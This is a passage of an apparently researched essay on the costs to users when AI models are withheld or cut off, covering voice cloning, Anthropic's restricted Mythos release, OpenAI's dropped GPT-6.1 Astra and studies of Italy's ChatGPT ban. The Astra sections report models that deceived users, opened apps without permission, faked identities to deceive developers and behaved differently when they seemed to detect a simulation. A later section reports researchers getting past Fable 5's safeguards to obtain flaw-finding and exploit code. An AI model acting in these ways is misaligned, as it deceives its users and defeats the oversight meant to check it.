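Cloning also plays a part in other categories, but IC3 does not separate it out. AI-related fraud against businesses cost about $30 million, and criminals used both written messages and cloned voices of executives. Fake job candidates, some with disguised voices and some with altered video, cost almost $13 million. If cloning caused all of these losses, the total including distress scams would still be only about $48 million. Investment fraud could add much more, since nobody knows how much of it depended on a convincing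 voice.

The true losses could be far larger than the reported ones. Many victims never complain, and IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, which many do not notice. The FBI made this point itself, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Some complaints may also blame AI wrongly, as when a frightened parent hears a good mimic on a bad line. If only one in 20 victims of cloned-voice distress scams reported the loss and mentioned AI, the true losses would be about $100 million a year.

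Even a perfect count of this fraud would not show how much the three companies prevented. People lost this money while Voicebox and VALL-E 2 were unavailable and OpenAI was restricting cloning to selected partners and customers, so criminals must have used other tools. The companies would have needed to estimate how much extra fraud would have followed if one more good cloning system had been on sale, and the IC3 figures do not help much with that. The increase could be close to zero if criminals already had all the cloning they wanted, or substantial if the new system was cheaper, more convincing or easier to use.

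### What rivals offered, and who still went without

When OpenAI announced its preview of Voice Engine, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of it to the general public, as Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) noted. Two months earlier, thousands of New Hampshire voters had received calls in a fake version of President Biden's voice. Withholding Voice Engine could not stop such calls, but it did keep one more supplier out of the market in an election year.

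OpenAI's Voice Engine might have been cheaper than ElevenLabs. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* gives its expected price as about $1 per hour of speech, compared with $11 per 100,000 characters at ElevenLabs. At an ordinary speaking pace, 100,000 characters is a little under two hours of speech, or around $6 an hour. The difference would matter to a company that narrates thousands of lessons or a fraudster who makes thousands of calls, but hardly to a patient who speaks through a device for a few minutes a day.

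By September 2026, Google had released a cloning model to developers. Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*, reports that it requires a 30-second sample and a spoken consent recording from the voice's owner, which the system compares with the sample. Every clip carries a watermark. The consent check is close to the speaker check that OpenAI had described two and a half years earlier as a condition for wide release, so the safeguard was practical by then. OpenAI still limited its own voice cloning to eligible customers.

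Businesses that wanted translated videos or a consistent brand voice probably lost little, since they could pay a start-up. People who could still speak could bank their voices by recording them for later use. People who had lost their speech suddenly were among the most likely to go without a cloned voice, as were speakers of languages such as Sheng that few commercial services cover well. In 2024, a patient's family might have found a start-up that accepted an old recording without checking whose voice it was, but such a service would also have let impostors clone other people's voices.

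The spoken consent checks that Google and OpenAI now use make it harder to clone a stranger's voice, but they also exclude the patients with the strongest claim to a clone. In Lifespan's programme, the doctors knew the patient and could confirm whose voice was on the school video. A developer could accept a hospital's confirmation like this instead of the spoken sentence, without opening cloning to anyone else.

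## Frontier models held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back general-purpose models, which people use for tasks as varied as contracts, code and homework. The forgone benefit is harder to trace for these models because millions of people would benefit from a better one, most of whom the developer could not identify in advance. Anthropic's case still offers better evidence than GPT-2 or voice cloning, because the company gave its withheld model to selected organisations and published some of what they did with it.

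### Claude Mythos from February to June

Employees at Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company first spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage internal systems, which it had never done before an internal launch.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The main reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

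An attacker who finds a software flaw must still write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, Willison (2026) quotes the results of an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

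Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could first. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

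Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it was concerned about ordinary but very widespread computer crime. It stated in the system card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its safety policy, and it judged the risk of catastrophe from the model to be low.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate scientific and security work would also go to the weaker model. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview received the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5 to selected biology researchers later, according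 to ForkLog, but Penn gave no clear timeline for wider access. Biologists whose questions triggered the safeguards were still waiting after June for a stronger model to answer them.

For everyone else, the length of the hold depends on when it began. Counting from 24 February to 9 June gives 105 days, but that includes testing Anthropic would have done before any launch. By 7 April it had finished the system card and could probably have released the model. Counting from then gives 63 days, so D in the loss formula is closer to two months than to four.

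### What the partners found and fixed

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

These totals overstate the benefit so far, because a flaw that somebody has found is still dangerous until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects show how few had got that far:

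| Stage by 22 May | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as that serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(Some of the 530 went to maintainers unchecked, at their request, so the fourth row is not simply a part of the third.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic expected many more soon, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It had also probably missed some patches that nobody announced. But it acknowledged that maintainers, many of them volunteers, had more reports than they could handle. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

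Restricting access to Mythos Preview probably lost the public little benefit in open-source security. If Anthropic had opened the model to every security researcher in April, they would have found more flaws, but those would have joined the backlog of flaws waiting to be patched, and few extra patches would have followed by June.

Companies that fix their own code are in a different position. Business customers used Opus 4.7, which was generally available, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic did not give the severity of those flaws, so the number cannot be compared with the 75. It does suggest that companies outside Glasswing had a useful alternative and lost mainly the chance to fix flaws that Mythos Preview could find and Opus could not.

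Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled experiment, and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time. Still, the comparison is the closest Anthropic's documents come to measuring v − v0, the gap between the withheld model and the alternative.

The model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. An older model might have caught the fraud too.

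Restricted access therefore preserved a good part of the defensive benefit but almost none of the rest, because the terms limited partners to cybersecurity. Anthropic described the model as also far better than its predecessors at programming, office work and research, but even a partner such as JPMorganChase could not use it for accounting. For uses outside cybersecurity, s, the share of the benefit that restricted access preserves, was about zero.

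There is little evidence of what those people missed. After Fable 5 came out, Mowshowitz reviewed it in his AI newsletter, in a post titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He described a "step change" and wrote that the model could suddenly help with work for which earlier models had not been worth using. He added that it was slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8, and often not worth the difference. This is only one enthusiast's account, but it suggests that people with hard problems lost far more from the hold than the average user did.

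### Who was left out

Most of the named partners were large American technology companies. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic conceded that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware well. It invited about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to join, provided they met its security requirements.

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or were about to get it, which is about one in a thousand if 200,000 needed such tools.

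Counting only the partners with access understates how many people benefited. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, everyone who installs the update benefits, and Anthropic chose partners with this in mind. It estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small hospital whose booking system was written by a local contractor benefits less, because a Windows patch doesn't fix flaws in that system.

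Small organisations also tend to install updates late. Attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, and Axios reported that Mythos took just 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Once attackers have a comparable model, an organisation that updates once a month is at serious risk. Commey's argument that restriction can hold back poor defenders more than rich attackers applies best to these small organisations.

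Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access from April, and since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include its most capable models. Organisations outside the United States faced a further uncertainty, as the June order to suspend Fable 5 showed. Willison, who was not a partner, called his exclusion bad news but thought extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

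### The cost that Anthropic named

On 21 October, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei listed nine decisions that had made AI safer at a commercial cost to the company. One was the decision to hold back Mythos. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

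A lost lead, like lost revenue, hurts the company, but it can benefit users. Anthropic loses its lead when rivals release models as good as its own, which give users an alternative. When rivals catch up faster, withholding a model hurts the developer more and everyone else less.

Rivals caught up quickly, which also limited how long the hold could protect anyone. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. By October, it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had a head start of about six months.

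### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but called off the launch on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

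Some reports called this a cancellation and others a delay. OpenAI never released the model under that name, but it said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, users would have had it 17 to 47 days before that. In the meantime they could use GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models that OpenAI also released, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Users who wanted to hand over whole tasks probably lost the most, because observers had expected the biggest improvement in work without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

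Even their loss may have been small, because OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was liable to deceive the person using it. Mythos Preview, by contrast, was dangerous because it worked so well for any user, including a criminal. Customers gain little from a model's independence if they have to check everything it does, and they may be worse off than before if it opens their apps without permission. For such a model, v is therefore lower than its test scores suggest.

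The harm that OpenAI avoided was also limited, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and had faults of its own. The decision prevented only whatever harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done beyond that of GPT-6 Astra. Jackson cites a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, published on the day of OpenAI's decision, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may not carry over to real work.

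GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). However, some early testers found that it got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing the work, though OpenAI thought some of them had missed late changes (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI also tightened its cyber safeguards, which may hinder some legitimate security testing (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*).

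### Anthropic's November pause

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. The company found that its misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. He said the pause would end when the classifiers improved but gave no date, so customers could not tell how long they would wait.

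The essay also announced that Anthropic was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the six weeks as the length of the release pause, but the training delay and the release pause were separate decisions about different models. OpenAI's decisions are easy to confuse in the same way, because the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week before it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra.

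| Decision in 2026 | What the company delayed | Did a working model exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Mythos Preview | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | Not in finished form |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes |
| Anthropic, by November | General release of new frontier models | Yes |
| Anthropic, by November | Full internal use of one frontier model | Yes |
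| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | No |

When a company delays a release, users start losing benefits on the day the model would otherwise have come out. A delay in training affects them only later, and only if it makes the finished model late. Researchers may make up some of the time by preparing better, so a six-week delay in training could mean a shorter delay for users. It would therefore be a mistake to enter six weeks as D in the formula and multiply by the number of people who use Claude today.

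### Models that only the developer uses

A model that outsiders cannot use may be in heavy use inside the company. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the April announcement. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had limited employees' use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. He presented this as a delay with significant drawbacks, which suggests that full internal use is normal. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a separate section on internal deployment.

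The best outside evidence on these models comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. It saw performance data for released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

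Outsiders could not have seen the speed-up clearly from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on those models, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old rate. The data on recent internal models rule that out and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

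METR did not publish how many months ahead the internal models were. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The published estimate is also rough. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

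If the pace of progress has really doubled, a two-month delay now deprives users of as much progress as a four-month delay used to. But if rivals are speeding up too, a good substitute will also appear sooner, so the total loss could be larger or smaller than before.

A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Users get nothing from that work until a later release. The developer could therefore hold the model back longer than it would if its own staff couldn't use it either.

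### The four-step test in 2026

Developers wrote much more about these models than OpenAI wrote about GPT-2, but hardly more about what users would lose.

| Document | Benefits named | People counted | Loss valued | Compared with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing announcement, April | Cyber defence and "myriad other benefits" | Only the partners | No | No |
| Mythos Preview system card, April | Cyber defence; skill at programming, office work and research | No | No | No |
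| Glasswing update, May | Flaws found and fixed | No | One fraud of $1.5 million | No |
| Glasswing expansion, June | Cyber defence | Hundreds of thousands who need access | No | No |
| OpenAI's statement on GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Greater persistence | No | No | No |
| Amodei's post, October | None for users | No | Only the company's lead | No |
| Amodei's essays, September and November | Cures, growth, science, less poverty | No | No | No |

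The June post gave a rough estimate of N, "hundreds of thousands", which none of the announcements about GPT-2 or voice cloning did. The estimate is vague and covers only cyber defence. The $100 million in credits is the most that Anthropic was prepared to give away at its own prices, not a measure of what the partners gained. The value to them could be far higher, or lower if they left credits unspent.

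For the last step, Anthropic could have started from its own April estimate that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, or about $86 billion over the nine weeks before Fable 5. Suppose that an open release would have raised this by 1%, or $860 million, and that 10 million people would have used the model. In money alone, the hold then prevented more loss than it caused unless those people would have gained an average of more than $86 each, or a little over $40 a month. The 1% and the 10 million are invented, but Anthropic could have replaced them with informed guesses, since it knew how capable the model was at cyberattacks and how many customers it had. The calculation also leaves out damage after June.

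In his essays, Amodei describes much larger benefits. In September he wrote that AI could "greatly accelerate economic growth rates" and cure most major diseases, and that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits". He also argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Together, these claims imply that slowing down would mean losing enormous benefits. If AI were eventually to save a million lives a year, reaching that point one month later would mean about 83,000 more deaths. Amodei may well think the added safety justifies such losses, and a slower pace could also make the cures more likely to arrive at all, but he did not estimate the losses. Such an estimate would also apply to slowing the whole field, not to holding back one model.

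### Hype, or too little restraint

Some people doubted that Anthropic withheld Mythos for safety reasons. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a sceptic on Reddit who accepted that the model could find flaws but suspected it was "extremely expensive" to run and perhaps not much good at anything else. Other Reddit users recalled GPT-2's delayed release and asked whether this was marketing again.

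The suspicion about quality now looks weak, because Anthropic sold a model of the same class to the public two months later and customers such as Mowshowitz found it better than anything else available. The suspicion about running costs is harder to dismiss, because Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models. If Anthropic also needed the time to make the model cheaper to run, some of the delay would have happened anyway, and the benefits lost during that part should not be attributed to caution.

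Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he thought the caution was justified. He looked up the OpenBSD fix in the public code and confirmed that the lines around it were about 27 years old. He also quoted people with no stake in Anthropic's publicity, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel and said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier but were now good. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was being cautious in 2019 about a model it did not understand, GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to specific exploits for software that nearly everyone uses.

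Jackson made a similar case for OpenAI. Talk of danger had unsettled investors, and the company held back its model the day before its annual developer conference, when a launch would have been most welcome. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

He himself objected to a private company making the decision at all. He wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during internal work, and that competitors further behind had every reason to release theirs regardless. He wanted governments to assess models and decide which are safe enough to release. That would take the decision away from companies that profit from a launch, but give it to officials in the same position as the FDA supervisor who would not sign an early approval for insulin.

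## What users lost when access to a model was cut off

A developer that holds back a model cannot observe what people would have done with it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by studying people who suddenly lost access to a model. This happened when Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had several outages that year, and when customers everywhere lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026.

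These interruptions show a model's value more clearly than an ordinary comparison between users and non-users. People who take up a new model early may already be more skilled or more motivated, so their higher output may not come from the model. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Code* that people adopt a tool at different times, which blurs any estimate of its effect. When a government or an outage cuts everyone off on the same day, their skill and motivation stay the same and only their access changes. Whatever they then fail to do, or do worse, reflects the part of the model's value that their next-best alternative could not replace.

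### Difference-in-differences

Output also rises and falls for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as holidays. Difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Suppose programmers in one country lose a model for a month while programmers in a neighbouring country keep it:

| Tasks finished per programmer per week | Before | During the cut-off | Change |
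|---|---|---|---|
| Country that loses the model | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Country that keeps it | 24 | 22 | −2 |

Output fell by three tasks a week in the first country and by two in the neighbouring country, which had no cut-off. The estimated effect of the cut-off is therefore −3 − (−2) = −1 task a week, or 5% of the original 20. Looking only at the first country would attribute all three lost tasks to the cut-off.

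The two countries can start at different levels of output, but the method assumes that their output would have changed by the same amount if neither had lost the model. Researchers can't check this directly, so they look at whether output in the two countries moved together in earlier weeks. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for periods when access did not change and should give a result close to zero.

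The estimate is an average over the whole affected group, including people who never used the model. If only a quarter of the programmers in the first country used it, an average loss of 5% means an average loss of 20% among users.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It reopened the service on 28 April with age checks and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no press reports predicting the order, so users had no chance to prepare.

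Researchers used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it keeps a dated public record of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first estimate in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that the Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered.

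That figure refers to releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for other people to download, and not to all the work Italians did. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. A developer can easily put off a release for two days, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suspected that many had spent the time finding a way round the ban.

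In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users over four workdays before the ban and four after, recording whether each person did any productive work on GitHub each day. Experienced developers showed no systematic change, although they closed somewhat fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of a productive day rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted a larger share of the changes these newer users proposed.

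The ban may have helped beginners because the ChatGPT of 2023 made many mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and users missed the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who relied on such answers could lose hours to faulty code. Kreitmeir and Raschky also suggest that ChatGPT may have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues studied the same ban and found nearly the opposite.

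| | Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | Bonabi and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four workdays before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Measure | Any productive work on a given day | Number of contributions in a week |
| All developers | No significant change | 6.4% less |
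| Newer users | More output | 15.2% less |
| Experienced users | No systematic change | No significant change |

### Why the estimates disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few, because software development goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Their own weekly figures do not fit that explanation well. Italian output was lower than in the week before the ban by 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. The largest fall was in the first week, 1–7 April, which includes all four workdays that Kreitmeir and Raschky examined.

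Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. A developer who makes six changes in a day instead of ten is still active, so a yes-or-no measure of activity misses the drop. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky found a similar pattern when they used counts. The teams also defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky used roughly the newer half of accounts, while Bonabi and colleagues used the newest quarter, who may have depended more on ChatGPT.

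Holidays could explain some of the 6.4% fall. The fall was statistically significant only in the first and fourth weeks of the ban, and only barely in the fourth. The first week ended on Good Friday, when some people may already have left for Easter, and the fourth included Italy's Liberation Day, on Tuesday 25 April. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days in each country, but this would not account for Italians who took extra days off around a holiday.

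Neither team could tell who had been using ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists this as a weakness of the evidence from the ban, along with the ban's short length and the use of VPNs, which make a computer appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the VPN problem by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people would have one. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs jumped within days. The average loss includes people who had never used ChatGPT and people who kept using it through a VPN, so it understates the loss to those who had to stop. For example, if a third of Italian developers had been using ChatGPT, an average loss of 6.4% would mean a loss of about 19% for each user.

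Developers also had a partial substitute in GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool that kept working throughout. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues treat these figures as similar. The gap could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if Copilot replaced part of what ChatGPT had done.

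They also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% rise in knowledge sharing, which covers reviews, bug reports and discussions. This is their weakest result. Knowledge sharing did not fall significantly during the ban, and afterwards it rose above its pre-ban level. Italians also had ChatGPT before the ban, so restored access alone cannot explain that rise.

The two teams largely agree that losing ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023 made little measurable difference to experienced developers. The evidence conflicts on whether the loss helped or hurt beginners.

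### Share prices and trading volume

Bertomeu and colleagues used stock prices to study the loss. They identified Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or speed up and matched them with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the exposed Italian firms did about 9% worse on the stock market than less exposed ones. Smaller and younger firms suffered most.

The 9% is too large to be the value of four weeks of ChatGPT. A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, one month's profit is less than 1% of a firm's value, so even a firm that earned nothing in April should have lost less than 1%. Investors must have feared something longer, such as permanent restrictions on AI. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest this too, because the shares had not rebounded two months after ChatGPT returned. They also found no significant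 change in the Italian market as a whole.

Their evidence on financial analysts is closer to a measure of lost work. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later version of the study by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, used AI-text detection software and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same firms. So the ban affected people in finance, even if developers could get around it with VPNs.

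Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied much shorter interruptions in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*. Between February and August 2023, ChatGPT had eight outages during US trading hours, averaging about two hours each. *Generative AI and the stock market*, by Chong, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop began about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was sharper for companies that had just published news.

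These results show that by 2023 many investors relied on ChatGPT, but they don't show how much the investors lost. Much of the trading may have been postponed rather than lost, because after a two-hour outage an investor can often make the same trade later that day. Trading volume is also a poor measure of benefit, since one side of a trade often gains at the other's expense. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run. That would benefit the public, but the fall in volume doesn't measure this benefit.

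### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the US Commerce Department issued the order that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so everyone lost access to the model. Anthropic's other models kept running.

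Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to the suspension. Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but if its findings are right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because anyone who wanted that help could get it from another model.

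The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Although a government caused this interruption, customers were in much the same position as people waiting for a withheld model. They had to use older models even though a better one existed.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to measure what Fable 5 was worth to programmers. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model to each pull request, which is a proposed change that someone can accept and merge into a project's code. Hua searched GitHub for these lines and found 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

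The 297 did lose access to Fable 5. They named it in 82% of their pull requests in the first three days and in under 1% during the suspension, when they named Opus 4.8 in three quarters of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, Fable 5 had scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%.

Hua then compared the share of pull requests merged within seven days when developers had Fable 5 (before and after the suspension) with the share during the suspension. Access to Fable 5 raised the share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of −1.4 to +4.3. Because this range includes zero, Fable 5 may have made no difference.

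| Outcome | Effect of access to Fable 5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within an hour | 0.0 points | −5.8 to +5.8 |
| Closed without a merge | −0.5 points | −3.0 to +2.1 |
| Reversed within 30 days | 0.0 points | −0.4 to +0.4 |
| Time from opening to merging | +8.4% | −9.0% to +29.2% |

These numbers are small in practice. Each developer opened about five pull requests a day, or 95 over 19 days. An extra 1.4 points comes to about one more merged change per developer in that time, and the top of the interval comes to about four. The developers also didn't slow down. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, though Hua had no reliable comparison group for this measure.

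Hua also examined five model upgrades between April and September 2026, comparing the same developers in the week before and the week after they switched. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). Developers chose whether to switch, so this comparison is weaker evidence about cause than the suspension, but its estimate is more precise and also shows no gain.

### How much weight the result can bear

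The developers merged about 92% of their pull requests without Fable 5, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by only about eight points. If the true effect were at the top of Hua's interval, Fable 5 would have led to the merging of about half the pull requests that otherwise failed, which would matter a good deal to the people who wrote them. The share of pull requests merged within an hour had more room to rise and did not change either, but its interval is wide.

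A merge is also weak evidence of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore shows that the author considered the work finished. Other people may be stricter. METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had already passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and found that many would not be merged (*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). If Fable 5 wrote cleaner code that would have pleased a strict reviewer, Hua's data would mostly not show it.

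The developers had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days when they lost it, which is enough time to try a model on familiar tasks but hardly enough to learn which harder jobs it can do. They then had it for two weeks after the suspension, but subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July and had to pay extra after that. Anthropic had also added a filter that passed more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the returning model scored 54.8% on one software benchmark, about ten points below its June result but still ahead of Opus 4.8 at 45.3%. Half of Hua's estimate therefore comes from a period when Fable 5 was rationed and somewhat worse at coding.

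After the suspension, 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5. This may understate how much developers had missed it. Another third named no model, mainly because one prolific developer used a custom label, and Fable 5's share of those that did name a model was about 41%. The cap and the extra charge must also have put some people off.

The data are noisy too. Hua ran a placebo test comparing the weeks before the release with the suspension, two periods when nobody in the group had Fable 5. The estimate should have been about zero but was −2.6 points, with an interval of −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, so the main analysis left out most of the work.

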